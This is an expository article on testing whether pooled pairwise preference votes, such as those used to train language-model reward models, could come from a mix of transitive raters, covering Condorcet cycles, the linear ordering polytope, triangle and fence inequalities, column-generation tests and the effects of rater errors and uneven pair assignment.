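# Testing pooled pairwise preference data for consistency with transitive raters

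## Pairwise votes from many raters and the question the test asks

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two options is better. Researchers collect these judgments to learn how people value gambles, snacks, images and, in recent years, language model answers. One person seldom judges every pair often enough to be informative, so researchers usually pool the votes of many people. The pooled votes can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. This may happen because individual voters contradict themselves, or because each voter ranks the options consistently but their rankings differ. A geometric test, with roots in the economics and mathematical psychology of around 1960, checks whether any mix of consistent rankings could have produced the pooled votes.

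### Collecting and pooling the votes

The people who compare the options are called annotators, labelers, voters or raters. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to compare outputs, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each contractor ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. Other projects show raters two answers at a time. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) read two answers side by side and marked one of five positions, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". After exclusions, 821 judgments by 87 people remained.

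The number of votes per pair varies widely. In the main data set of *HPSv3* (2025), a project on generated images, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons of language-model answers, has four votes on each comparison, from a pool of 227 raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) samples only one of those four votes for training, to mimic what developers typically gather. One of the data sets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a single labeler for most comparisons.

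Pooling combines all raters' votes on each pair into a vote share. If 60 of 100 votes favor option i over option j, the share is 0.6. This share estimates the pooled choice probability p(i,j), the probability that a randomly drawn rater picks i over j on a randomly drawn occasion. When raters must pick one of the two, p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j), so each pair needs only one number. (A scale with a middle position first needs a rule for ties.) The shares for different pairs describe the same population only under random assignment, meaning that the pairs a rater sees do not depend on that rater's preferences. If programmers judged A against B and poets judged B against C, the two shares would describe different populations. Filtering also changes the data. *HPSv3* used only pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95% for training, which discards most of the disagreement.

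Very different crowds can produce a share of 0.6, as Si points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026). Every rater might pick i six times in ten, or 60% of raters might always pick i while the other 40% always pick j. The second case is pure heterogeneity, where heterogeneity means differences between raters in how they rank the same options. Real crowds probably do some of both. When ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments three days later, they favored the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Raters may waver because they change their minds, or because they have a stable ranking but sometimes pick the lower-ranked option by mistake. They may make this mistake more often on pairs that are harder to compare, a factor Si calls comparison difficulty.

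### Fitting a reward model

Developers of language models collect the votes in order to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the canonical reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option i one number r_i and sets

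$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

The log-odds that one option beats another equal its score minus the other's. Options with equal scores each win half the time. When the difference is ln 2, about 0.69, the higher-scoring option wins two times in three, and when it is about 2.2, that option wins nine times in ten.

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

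$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Minimizing the loss makes the recorded votes as probable as the model allows. The formula does not depend on who cast each vote. If two raters disagree about a pair, their votes pull its scores in opposite directions, and the fitted gap between the scores reflects how the votes split.

### Condorcet's three groups

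A linear order is a complete ranking of the options without ties or cycles. Every linear order is transitive, meaning that if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C. A transitive rater is someone whose choices on any one occasion follow some linear order, though the order may change between occasions.

Now take three equal groups of raters who never change their minds and never make a mistake.

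| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A-B-C | A | B | A |
| One third | B-C-A | B | B | C |
| One third | C-A-B | A | C | C |
| Pooled | | p(A,B) = 2/3 | p(B,C) = 2/3 | p(C,A) = 2/3 |

Any two of the groups agree on exactly one comparison, and there they outvote the remaining group. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a majority cycle, even though no rater has contradicted themselves. Nicolas de Condorcet published this observation in a 1785 essay on majority decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it with the same three equal groups. The cycle survives unequal splits as long as each group makes up less than half of the raters. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) singles out this case for people who compare language-model outputs.

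No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these numbers. A rate of 2/3 requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A would each have to equal 0.69. But these three differences always add up to zero. With equally many votes on each pair, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A single score places every answer on one ordered axis, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, so it cannot represent a cycle.

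### Why majority cycles do not expose inconsistent raters

Economists had precise versions of the idea that choice rates should line up long before anyone trained a reward model. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, defined two of them and credited the names to B. Vail. Weak stochastic transitivity requires, for any three options,

$$\text{if } p(i,j)\ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p(j,k)\ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } p(i,k)\ge \tfrac12$$

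Under the same condition, strong stochastic transitivity has the stricter requirement that p(i,k) be at least the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k). The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both, because the log-odds of preferring i to k equal the log-odds of preferring i to j plus the log-odds of preferring j to k.

In the 1958 paper, these probabilities described one person, who might choose differently each time the same wagers came up. With pooled votes, they describe a group. For forced choices, weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when the majority preferences are transitive, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober explain in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). It therefore fails for Condorcet's three groups, even though none of the raters is irrational. The failure does rule out a crowd that shares one ranking and departs from it only by mistake, less than half the time on each pair.

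Intransitive raters can also produce pooled votes with no majority cycle. If half the raters always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half always choose the reverse, every pooled rate is 1/2. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, although no rater is transitive. If the first group is instead two thirds of the raters, the pooled rates for A over B, B over C and C over A are all 2/3, the same rates that Condorcet's groups of transitive raters produce.

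Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single person. A doctoral student, Jim, repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. Jim begins to doubt her rationality. But she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always picks whichever place is closer. Her choices follow a linear order on any given day, and pooling them across days produces a cycle by the same arithmetic as Condorcet's, with days in place of groups.

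A fellow student's advisor picks A over B in 90% of cases, B over C in 90%, and A over C in 70%, so his majority choices form a ranking. But he can't be choosing by distance, even if he moves between choices. Whenever C is closer than A, either B is closer than A or C is closer than B. Each of these happens only 10% of the time, so he should pick C over A in at most 20% of cases, but he does so in 30%. A check for majority cycles would not flag him, but it would flag the first advisor, who could be choosing by distance.

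A violation of strong stochastic transitivity also doesn't show that any individual rater is inconsistent. If 60% of raters rank the options A-B-C and 40% rank them C-A-B, the majorities agree with the ranking A-B-C. But p(A,B) is 1 while p(A,C) is only 0.6, which violates the condition.

### Could any mix of rankings have produced the votes?

A better question ignores majorities and uses the rates themselves. Do weights w exist on the linear orders, none of them negative and all of them summing to 1, such that for every pair

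$$p(i,j) = \sum_{\text{orders that rank } i \text{ above } j} w(\text{order})\,?$$

Giving each of the three rankings a weight of 1/3 reproduces Condorcet's numbers, but no mix of rankings produces 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The test doesn't require knowing or guessing the crowd's true composition, because it only checks whether some composition could produce the observed numbers.

Geometrically, each linear order is a point with one coordinate per pair of options, each equal to 0 or 1. The possible mixes of orders fill the solid that has these points as its corners, called the linear ordering polytope. For three options, two inequalities and the limits of 0 and 1 on each rate define it.

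The weights can stand for shares of people, or for shares of the occasions on which one person ranks the options in a certain way. Pooled votes usually blend the two, which doesn't matter for this question because if each rater is a mix of linear orders, the whole pool is too. Pooling does not always preserve stochastic transitivity. For example, each of Condorcet's groups satisfies the strong version, but their pooled votes violate even the weak version.

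### Origins, and two meanings of "random utility"

Condorcet's ideas reached modern researchers largely through the economist Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A 1952 paper by George-Théodule Guilbaud started a French literature on the logic behind the paradox. The question about mixes came instead from attempts to explain why people given the same options do not always make the same choice.

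Block and Marschak introduced random utility models in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959), which appeared in a collected volume in 1960. In these models, a person's utilities for the options are random, and the person picks whichever option has the higher utility. Block and Marschak also showed that in many cases such models are equivalent to random orderings, as Doignon and Saito recount in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022). For pairs, *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states without qualification that the choice probabilities that random utilities can generate are exactly the mixes of linear orders. This is because each draw of utilities ranks the options, barring ties, and every ranking has utilities that yield it.

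Half a century later, Regenwetter and colleagues applied the idea to experiments on intransitive choice, many of them designed to provoke it. Of 107 data sets with votes pooled across participants, 12 had choice shares outside the linear ordering polytope. Only four of these violations were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on this result because some of the studies had let participants change earlier choices, so the votes may not have been independent. More recently, Si has extended the question to crowds whose members also choose with some randomness, and *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) addresses how to compute the answer.

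The name "random utility model" now causes some confusion because it has two meanings. Doignon and Saito note that in economics it refers to any probability distribution over strict rankings. In machine-learning papers, it often has a narrower meaning. Zeng and colleagues, for example, start from a fixed reward for each answer plus a random term. They derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that the random terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. If the random terms can depend on one another in any way, the narrow model becomes the broad one. If they are independent and identically distributed, the model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out Condorcet's three groups, although the broad model allows them.

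## The inequalities that consistent rankings impose on pooled votes

For three options, the pooled votes can be summarized by the three numbers p(1,2), p(2,3) and p(3,1), which are the coordinates of a point in the unit cube. If all raters shared one ranking and never made a mistake, each number would be 0 or 1, so the point would be at a corner of the cube. Six of the eight corners correspond to the six possible rankings, and the other two correspond to cycles.

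| Corner | p(1,2) | p(2,3) | p(3,1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2-3-1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-1-2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1-3-2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-1-3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3-2-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The reverse cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Mixing the rankings

A crowd whose members hold different rankings sits at the weighted average of their corners. If 60% of raters rank the options 1-2-3 and 40% rank them 3-1-2, the pooled votes are

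$$0.6 \times (1,1,0) + 0.4 \times (1,0,1) = (1,\ 0.6,\ 0.4)$$

The linear ordering polytope is the set of all such averages. It is the region enclosed by a sheet wrapped tightly around the six ranking corners. It leaves out the two cyclic corners and some of the space near them.

This polytope is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Pooling two raters' votes gives a point on the line between their own points, provided each rater's share of the votes is the same for every pair. Adding raters one at a time repeats this step, so if every rater's own rates lie in the polytope, the pooled rates do too, however much the raters disagree. For example, two raters with the opposite rankings 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 average out to 1/2 on every pair, which is the center of the cube. Pooled rates outside the polytope therefore need an explanation besides disagreement, such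 as rater errors or too small a sample.

*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) builds the same kind of solid for any number of options n. The space has n(n−1)/2 dimensions, one for each pair's rate, and the solid has one corner for each of the n! rankings.

### The triangle inequalities

The last column of the table gives the triangle sum, S = p(1,2) + p(2,3) + p(3,1). No ranking can put 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, so none reaches a sum of 3. Nor can a ranking reverse all three of these comparisons, since that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore contributes 1 or 2, and an average of ones and twos lies between 1 and 2:

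$$1 \le p(1,2)+p(2,3)+p(3,1) \le 2$$

These are the triangle inequalities. For three options, they and the limits of 0 and 1 on each rate fully define the polytope. S is a whole number at every corner of the cube and changes by 1 along every edge, so the plane S = 2 meets the edges only at corners, the three that neighbor the cyclic corner (1,1,1). Cutting along this plane therefore removes the cyclic corner without creating any new ones. Cutting along S = 1 removes the opposite cyclic corner, (0,0,0), in the same way. The remaining solid has only the six ranking corners, so it is the polytope.

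Since p(3,1) = 1 − p(1,3), the upper limit on S is the same as

$$p(1,3) \ge p(1,2)+p(2,3)-1$$

The second advisor broke this rule. His rates of 90% for A over B and for B over C require at least 80% for A over C, but his rate was only 70%, so his triangle sum was 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1.

Condorcet's three groups have a triangle sum of exactly 2, so their pooled votes lie on the surface of the polytope, at the center of the triangular face with corners 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Condorcet's mix is the only one that fits these votes, because any weight on another ranking would make the sum less than 2, and only equal shares of these three rankings give 2/3 on every pair. No mix of consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle in which all three majorities exceed two thirds, because the sum would then exceed 2. With three majorities of 0.7, for example, it would be 2.1.

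### What changes at six options

With more options, every set of three must satisfy the triangle inequalities, because deleting the other options from a ranking leaves a ranking of the three. Dridi proved in 1980 that these inequalities and the limits of 0 and 1 suffice for up to five options but not for six or more, as Smeulders, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2018) recount in *Testing Probabilistic Models of Choice using Column Generation*. The shortest complete list of inequalities then grows very quickly, according to the counts that *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* collects:

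| Options | Pairs | Rankings | Inequalities in the shortest complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 40 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 910 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 |

Five options give 40 inequalities, two for each of the ten triples and two for each of the ten pairs. For six options, only 70 of the 910 inequalities are of these two kinds. Davis-Stober and colleagues knew of no complete list for more than seven options.

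One of the new kinds is the fence inequality. Divide six options into three pairs of partners, a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₃. The inequality is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} p(a_i,b_i) \;-\; \sum_{i\ne j} p(a_i,b_j) \;\le\; 1$$

The left side adds up how often each a beats its own partner and subtracts how often each a beats the other two b's. Suppose a ranking places a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂. Then it must also place a₁ above b₂ or a₂ above b₁. Otherwise a₁ would be above b₁, b₁ above a₂, a₂ above b₂ and b₂ above a₁, which is a cycle. So whenever two a's beat their own partners, at least one of them also beats the other's partner. If exactly two a's beat their partners in a ranking, the left side for that ranking is at most 2 − 1 = 1. If all three do, this holds for each of the three pairs of a's, so the left side is at most 3 − 3 = 0.

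In words, the a's can't often beat their own partners while almost always losing to the other b's. Suppose each a beats its partner half the time and never beats another b, while the a's tie with one another and so do the b's. All 20 triples then have triangle sums between 1 and 2. But any ranking that puts two a's above their partners must also put one of those a's above the other's partner, which never happens here. The three wins over partners would therefore have to come from three non-overlapping groups, each containing half the crowd, so no mix of rankings can produce these votes.

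Cohen and Falmagne introduced the fence inequalities in a 1978 manuscript as a counterexample to a conjecture of Marschak. Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt found them independently in 1985. Larger versions have four or more pairs of partners.

### Searching for a mix directly

Instead of checking inequalities, one can look for the mix itself. Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma, in *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, do this with a linear program, meaning a search for the smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Each ranking gets a weight w of at least 0. The program minimizes the total weight, subject to one constraint for each ordered pair of options:

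$$\sum_{\text{orders that rank } i \text{ above } j} w(\text{order}) \;\ge\; p(i,j)$$

Every ranking places either i above j or j above i, so the total weight is at least p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. If the total equals 1, every constraint holds with equality and the weights reproduce the votes exactly. If the smallest possible total is above 1, no mix of rankings can reproduce the votes.

The linear program has one variable per ranking, so with 20 options it has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ variables but only 380 constraints. It always has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints, so that solution uses at most 380 rankings. Column generation therefore starts with a few rankings and adds others only when they could improve the solution.

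Solving the program for the first few rankings also gives each constraint a dual value, the rate at which the total weight would grow if p(i,j) were slightly higher. A ranking's score is the sum of the dual values for all the pairs (i,j) in which it places i above j. Adding a ranking that scores more than 1 may lower the total weight, so the algorithm searches for one, adds it and solves the program again. It stops when the total weight reaches 1 or no ranking scores more than 1.

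If the total weight is still above 1 at that point, the dual values give an inequality that the votes violate. Every ranking scores at most 1, so every mix of rankings does too. The votes' score is the sum of each dual value times the corresponding p(i,j). By strong duality, this score equals the total weight, which is more than 1. Geometrically, the dual values define a plane with the whole polytope on one side and the votes on the other. *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Smeulders, 2018) uses the same kind of search to measure how far data lie from the nearest point that rational choosers could produce.

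### A four-option example

*Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options. Option 1 beats each of the others in 90% of votes, options 2 and 3 each beat option 4 in 90%, and options 2 and 3 tie.

Suppose the search starts with only the rankings 1-2-3-4 and 4-3-2-1. Only 1-2-3-4 places 1 above 2, so its weight must be 0.9. Only 4-3-2-1 places 3 above 2, so its weight must be 0.5. The total is 1.4, which exceeds the limit of 1. One valid set of dual values is 1 for "1 above 2", 1 for "3 above 2" and 0 for everything else. The ranking 1-3-2-4 places both 1 and 3 above 2, so it scores 2 and the algorithm can add it. The best weights are now 0.5 for 1-2-3-4, 0.4 for 1-3-2-4 and 0.1 for 4-3-2-1. These add up to 1, so the votes lie in the polytope, and the search used only three of the 24 rankings.

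Now lower p(1,4) from 0.9 to 0.6 and leave the other rates alone. Every majority stays the same, and 1-2-3-4 still agrees with all of them. But the triangle sum for options 1, 2 and 4 rises from 1.9 to

$$p(1,2)+p(2,4)+p(4,1) = 0.9+0.9+0.4 = 2.2$$

The linear program's smallest total weight is now 1.1. One optimal dual solution assigns 1/2 to each of "1 above 2", "2 above 4" and "4 above 1", and 0 to the rest. No ranking can meet all three conditions, so none scores more than 1, while the votes score half of 2.2, or 1.1. Doubling the dual values gives the triangle inequality again. For the votes to be consistent with transitive raters again, p(1,4) would have to be at least 0.8.

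### How far the search can go

Smeulders and colleagues tested column generation on artificial data with 20 options. One version took less than two seconds on average to confirm that data made from 20 random rankings were consistent with transitive raters, and about a minute for data made from only five. Data made from few rankings tend to lie close to the surface of the polytope, where fewer combinations of rankings fit. The same version rejected random rates in less than 0.2 seconds.

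The researchers also built 20 harder data sets that satisfied every triangle inequality but lay outside the polytope. So with many options, checking every triple can miss inconsistent data. Rejecting one of these sets took over 20 minutes on average, until the researchers let the algorithm stop as soon as no ranking scored as high as the votes. That is enough to reject the data, because a mix of rankings cannot score higher than every ranking in it. The average time fell to 16 seconds in the fastest version.

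However, checking triples may catch most failures in less contrived data. When Smeulders and colleagues simulated data from 32 people's choices among eight options, nearly all the violated inequalities the algorithm found were triangle inequalities. They cut the computing time per person from 57 seconds to about one by saving these inequalities and checking new data against them first.

The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of options. Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021) proved a similar hardness result for a related test of consumer demand. Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid the long list of inequalities by treating each ranking as a path through a network. The network can have a node for every subset of the options, and each step of a path adds the next option in the ranking. A mix of rankings is a flow through the network, and for eight options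 the flow must satisfy only 1,024 inequalities instead of hundreds of millions. The network more than doubles in size with each extra option, so this approach also becomes impractical for large sets.

When the votes lie inside the polytope, many mixes of rankings usually fit them, as Aledo and colleagues show. At least one of these mixes always contains at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is seven for four options and 191 for 20.

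### Bradley-Terry scores and stochastic transitivity

Bradley-Terry data always lie inside the polytope. We can construct a mix of rankings that fits them by giving each option the weight v = e^r, where r is its score. We draw the top option with probability proportional to these weights, then draw the second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. Draws of other options don't affect the odds between i and j, so i ranks above j with odds of v_i to v_j, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, option 1 ranks above option 2 two thirds of the time. Every ranking has a positive probability, so Bradley-Terry data never touch the polytope's surface, where Condorcet's groups lie.

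The same holds for Thurstone's model, which adds normally distributed noise to each option's score. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) treats it as a special case of the random utility model, and so of a mix of rankings. Like the Bradley-Terry model, Thurstone's model implies weak stochastic transitivity, as *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes. But in general, neither weak stochastic transitivity nor membership in the polytope implies the other, as the example of the two advisors shows.

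For three options, the two conditions remove different parts of the cube. Cutting the cube in half along each axis gives eight smaller cubes, and weak stochastic transitivity rules out the two that contain the cyclic corners. The polytope instead loses two pyramids, which have their tips at those corners and extend along the edges into the neighboring small cubes. If one drew the three rates at random, each combination of results would come up this often:

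| Weak stochastic transitivity | In the polytope | Share of the cube | Example: p(1,2), p(2,3), p(3,1) | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 62.5% | 0.67, 0.67, 0.20 | 1.53 |
| Yes | No | 12.5% | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.2 |
| No | Yes | 4.2% | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 |
| No | No | 20.8% | 0.65, 0.65, 0.9 | 2.2 |

The example in the top row comes from Bradley-Terry weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the one with three rates of 2/3 is Condorcet's. The other two are from Si, who explains the 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 case with one person who prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 but finds 1 and 3 especially hard to compare.

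Stronger conditions do guarantee the triangle inequalities. Moderate stochastic transitivity, an intermediate condition that Si also considers, requires that if i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. The triangle sum p(i,j) + p(j,k) + 1 − p(i,k) is then at most 1 plus the larger of the two rates, so it can't exceed 2. It can't fall below 1 either, because p(i,j) and p(j,k) add up to at least 1. For up to five options, any votes that satisfy moderate or strong stochastic transitivity therefore lie in the polytope.

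Membership also becomes more demanding as the number of options grows. The polytope fills two thirds of the cube for three options, but Smeulders and colleagues cite a simulation in which only about 5% of randomly drawn sets of rates fall inside it for five options. Weak stochastic transitivity is easier to satisfy by chance, since with five options it allows 120 of the 1,024 small cubes, or about 12% of the space.

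## What a failure or a pass shows about individual raters

With unlimited votes on every pair, the vote shares would equal the pooled choice probabilities, and sampling error could not put them outside the polytope. Real data are never this good, but the test can reveal no more about raters than it would in this ideal case. Under random assignment, a failure would rule out a crowd made up entirely of transitive raters, however much they disagree, but it would leave several ordinary explanations. A pass would rule out much less than a failure would.

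### How many answers must be cyclic

Suppose a rater judges all three pairs of three options on one occasion. The three answers form a response pattern, which is either a ranking or one of the two cycles. The triangle sum S is the average number of the choices "1 over 2", "2 over 3" and "3 over 1" in a pattern. A ranking contains at most two of them, the forward cycle all three, and the reverse cycle none. If the forward cycle makes up a share c of all patterns and the reverse cycle a share d, then

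$$S \;\le\; 3c + 2(1-c-d) \;=\; 2 + c - 2d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \;\ge\; S-2+2d \;\ge\; S-2$$

If S is 2.15, at least 15% of the patterns are therefore forward cycles. Reverse cycles raise this minimum because they lower the sum. If 5% of the patterns are reverse cycles, at least 25% must be forward cycles. If S is below 1, the share of reverse cycles is at least 1 − S, by the same argument.

In many data sets, each rater judged only one pair, so the data contain no complete patterns. The bound then applies to the answers the raters would have given to all three pairs. Random assignment makes the votes on each pair a fair sample of those answers. The bound holds whether or not a rater's three answers depend on one another.

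However, this is a count of patterns, not people. With S at 2.15, 15% of the raters might always answer in a cycle, or every rater might do so 15% of the time. A rater with a consistent ranking can also produce a cyclic pattern by making a single error. For example, a rater who ranks the options 1-2-3 and has an independent 10% chance of error on each comparison will give a cyclic pattern 9% of the time.

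### Errors that vary from pair to pair

A noisy rater's pooled rates still pass the test if the rater has the same error rate e on every pair. Such a rater picks the higher-ranked option with probability 1 − e. Someone who followed the same ranking on a share 1 − e of occasions and its reverse on the rest would have identical rates. These rates are a mix of two linear orders, so they lie in the polytope for any number of options. For three options, the triangle sum is either 2 − e or 1 + e. A crowd of such raters also passes, even if the ranking and e differ from rater to rater.

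Uneven errors can cause a failure. In Si's example, a rater has the stable ranking A-B-C but finds A and C hard to compare. If the rater picks A over B at a rate of 0.9, B over C at 0.9 and A over C at 0.6, the triangle sum is 2.2. At least 20% of this rater's patterns must then be cyclic, and 33% are if the errors are independent.

In general, if a rater ranks the options 1-2-3 and has error rates e₁₂, e₂₃ and e₁₃, the triangle sum is

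$$S = (1-e_{12}) + (1-e_{23}) + e_{13} = 2 + e_{13} - (e_{12}+e_{23})$$

It exceeds 2 only if the rater makes more errors comparing the best option with the worst than on the other two pairs combined. This is a fairly strange pattern, because those two options are the furthest apart in value.

Si describes such raters with the formula

$$p(i,j) = F\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{c_{ij}}\right)$$

where u is the value of an option to the rater, c is the comparison difficulty of the pair, and F is an increasing function with F(−z) = 1 − F(z). If c can be any positive number for each pair, the formula is equivalent to weak stochastic transitivity. If comparison difficulty must behave like a distance, so that A and C are no harder to compare than A and B plus B and C, it is equivalent to the moderate version. In Si's example of laptops, two that differ only in color are easy to compare, while two with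 different operating systems, speeds and storage are hard. Strong stochastic transitivity corresponds to a model in which the rates depend only on the values of the two options.

In the 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 example, comparing A with C must be more difficult than the other two comparisons put together, whatever the choice of F, so comparison difficulty cannot behave like a distance. If F is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, comparing A with C must be about 5.4 times as difficult as the other two combined.

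To allow for disagreement as well, Si asks whether rates are "collectively rationalizable" by a model, meaning that some weighted average of raters who each satisfy the model can produce them. For three options, raters who satisfy strong or moderate stochastic transitivity can collectively produce exactly the rates that transitive raters can, with S between 1 and 2. Weak stochastic transitivity allows more:

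$$\tfrac12 \;\le\; p(1,2)+p(2,3)+p(3,1) \;\le\; \tfrac52$$

Under weak stochastic transitivity, a rater picks the lower-ranked option at most half the time, so S reaches its upper limit when the rater makes no errors on 1 versus 2 or 2 versus 3 and guesses on 1 versus 3. A rater with the reverse ranking who guesses on the same pair gives the lower limit. Pooling averages the raters' values of S, so no crowd of such raters can fall outside the limits. Si shows that, conversely, for any rates within the limits, some crowd of such raters would produce them.

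For three options, only a triangle sum below 1/2 or above 5/2 rules out raters with stable rankings and errors that vary by pair. Such raters can produce about 96% of all possible combinations of rates, compared with 67% for transitive raters. They could not produce rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 around the cycle, because the sum is 2.7. This assumes that raters are right at least half the time, but most might make the same mistake if a wrong answer looks better.

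Some failures require both disagreement and uneven errors. Si's rates of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9 around the cycle are an example. The majority cycle rules out a single ranking with errors below one half, and the triangle sum of 2.2 rules out disagreement alone. But two equally common types of rater can produce these rates:

| | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 3 over 1 | Stable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3-1-2 |
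| Second type | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2-3-1 |
| Pooled | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.9 | |

### A failure that no set of three reveals

With more options, even errors that depend only on how far apart two options are can cause a failure. Si finds that with up to six options, a crowd of raters who satisfy strong stochastic transitivity can always be replaced by a crowd of transitive raters with the same pooled rates. With seven or more options, this is not always possible.

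Si's counterexample is a single noisy rater who compares seven options, numbered from best to worst. The rater picks the better option almost always (say, 98% of the time) if the two are three or more places apart, but only slightly more often than chance (say, 52%) if they are closer. The rates never fall as the distance grows, so they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. With these rates, every set of three options also satisfies the triangle inequalities.

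To see why no mix of rankings fits, consider seven upsets, each of which puts an option above one that is one or two places better:

3 over 1, 5 over 3, 7 over 5, 5 over 4, 4 over 2, 6 over 4, 4 over 3

We can arrange them in a ring, with the last next to the first. A ranking with two neighboring upsets must also contain an upset between distant options. For example, a ranking that puts 3 above 1 and 5 above 3 must also put 5 above 1. Each of the seven neighboring pairs forces a different distant upset.

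At most three items on a ring of seven can avoid being neighbors. A ranking with more than three of the listed upsets therefore contains at least one of the distant upsets for each extra one. In every ranking, and so in every mix of rankings, the number of listed upsets minus the number of these distant upsets is at most 3. But the rater produces each listed upset 48% of the time and each distant one 2% of the time, so the average is

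$$7\times 0.48 - 7\times 0.02 = 3.22$$

As Si explains, a crowd would have to split almost evenly on nearby options while nearly everyone agreed on distant ones, and rankings can't produce both results. A response pattern with cycles can contain all seven listed upsets and none of the distant ones, which gives a difference of 7 instead of 3. So, by the same reasoning as the earlier bound, at least 0.22/4, or 5.5%, of the rater's patterns must contain a cycle.

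Bradley-Terry raters also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but never fail the test. The failure in Si's example comes from the sudden jump from near-guessing to near-certainty. With seven or more options, a failure therefore doesn't even show that some pairs are harder to compare than their difference in value suggests.

### Who judged which pair, and when

All of this assumes random assignment. Without it, consistent raters who make no errors can produce the most extreme failure possible. Suppose Condorcet's three groups each judge only one pair:

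| Group's ranking | Pair it judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | A or B | A wins every vote |
| B-C-A | B or C | B wins every vote |
| C-A-B | C or A | C wins every vote |

The triangle sum is 3, but no response pattern is a cycle, because the votes on the three pairs come from three different populations. If they came from one population, a sum of 3 would mean that every pattern is a cycle.

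A much smaller imbalance can be enough to cause a failure. If all three groups judge every pair in equal numbers, one group dissents on each pair and the triangle sum is exactly 2. If the dissenting group supplies only 30% of each pair's votes, the sum rises to 2.1. Such imbalances can arise unplanned, for example if raters may skip pairs and those with a certain taste skip more often. A crowd well inside the polytope can have a larger imbalance and still pass. If every rater judges every pair, imbalance can't explain a failure.

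The position of the options on the screen can have a similar effect. Suppose the screen always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. Someone who always clicks on the left answer then votes for a cycle. If the other raters have a triangle sum of 1.9, the pooled sum exceeds 2 once slightly more than 9% of all votes are of this kind. Randomizing the sides turns these votes into coin flips, which lie at the center of the polytope.

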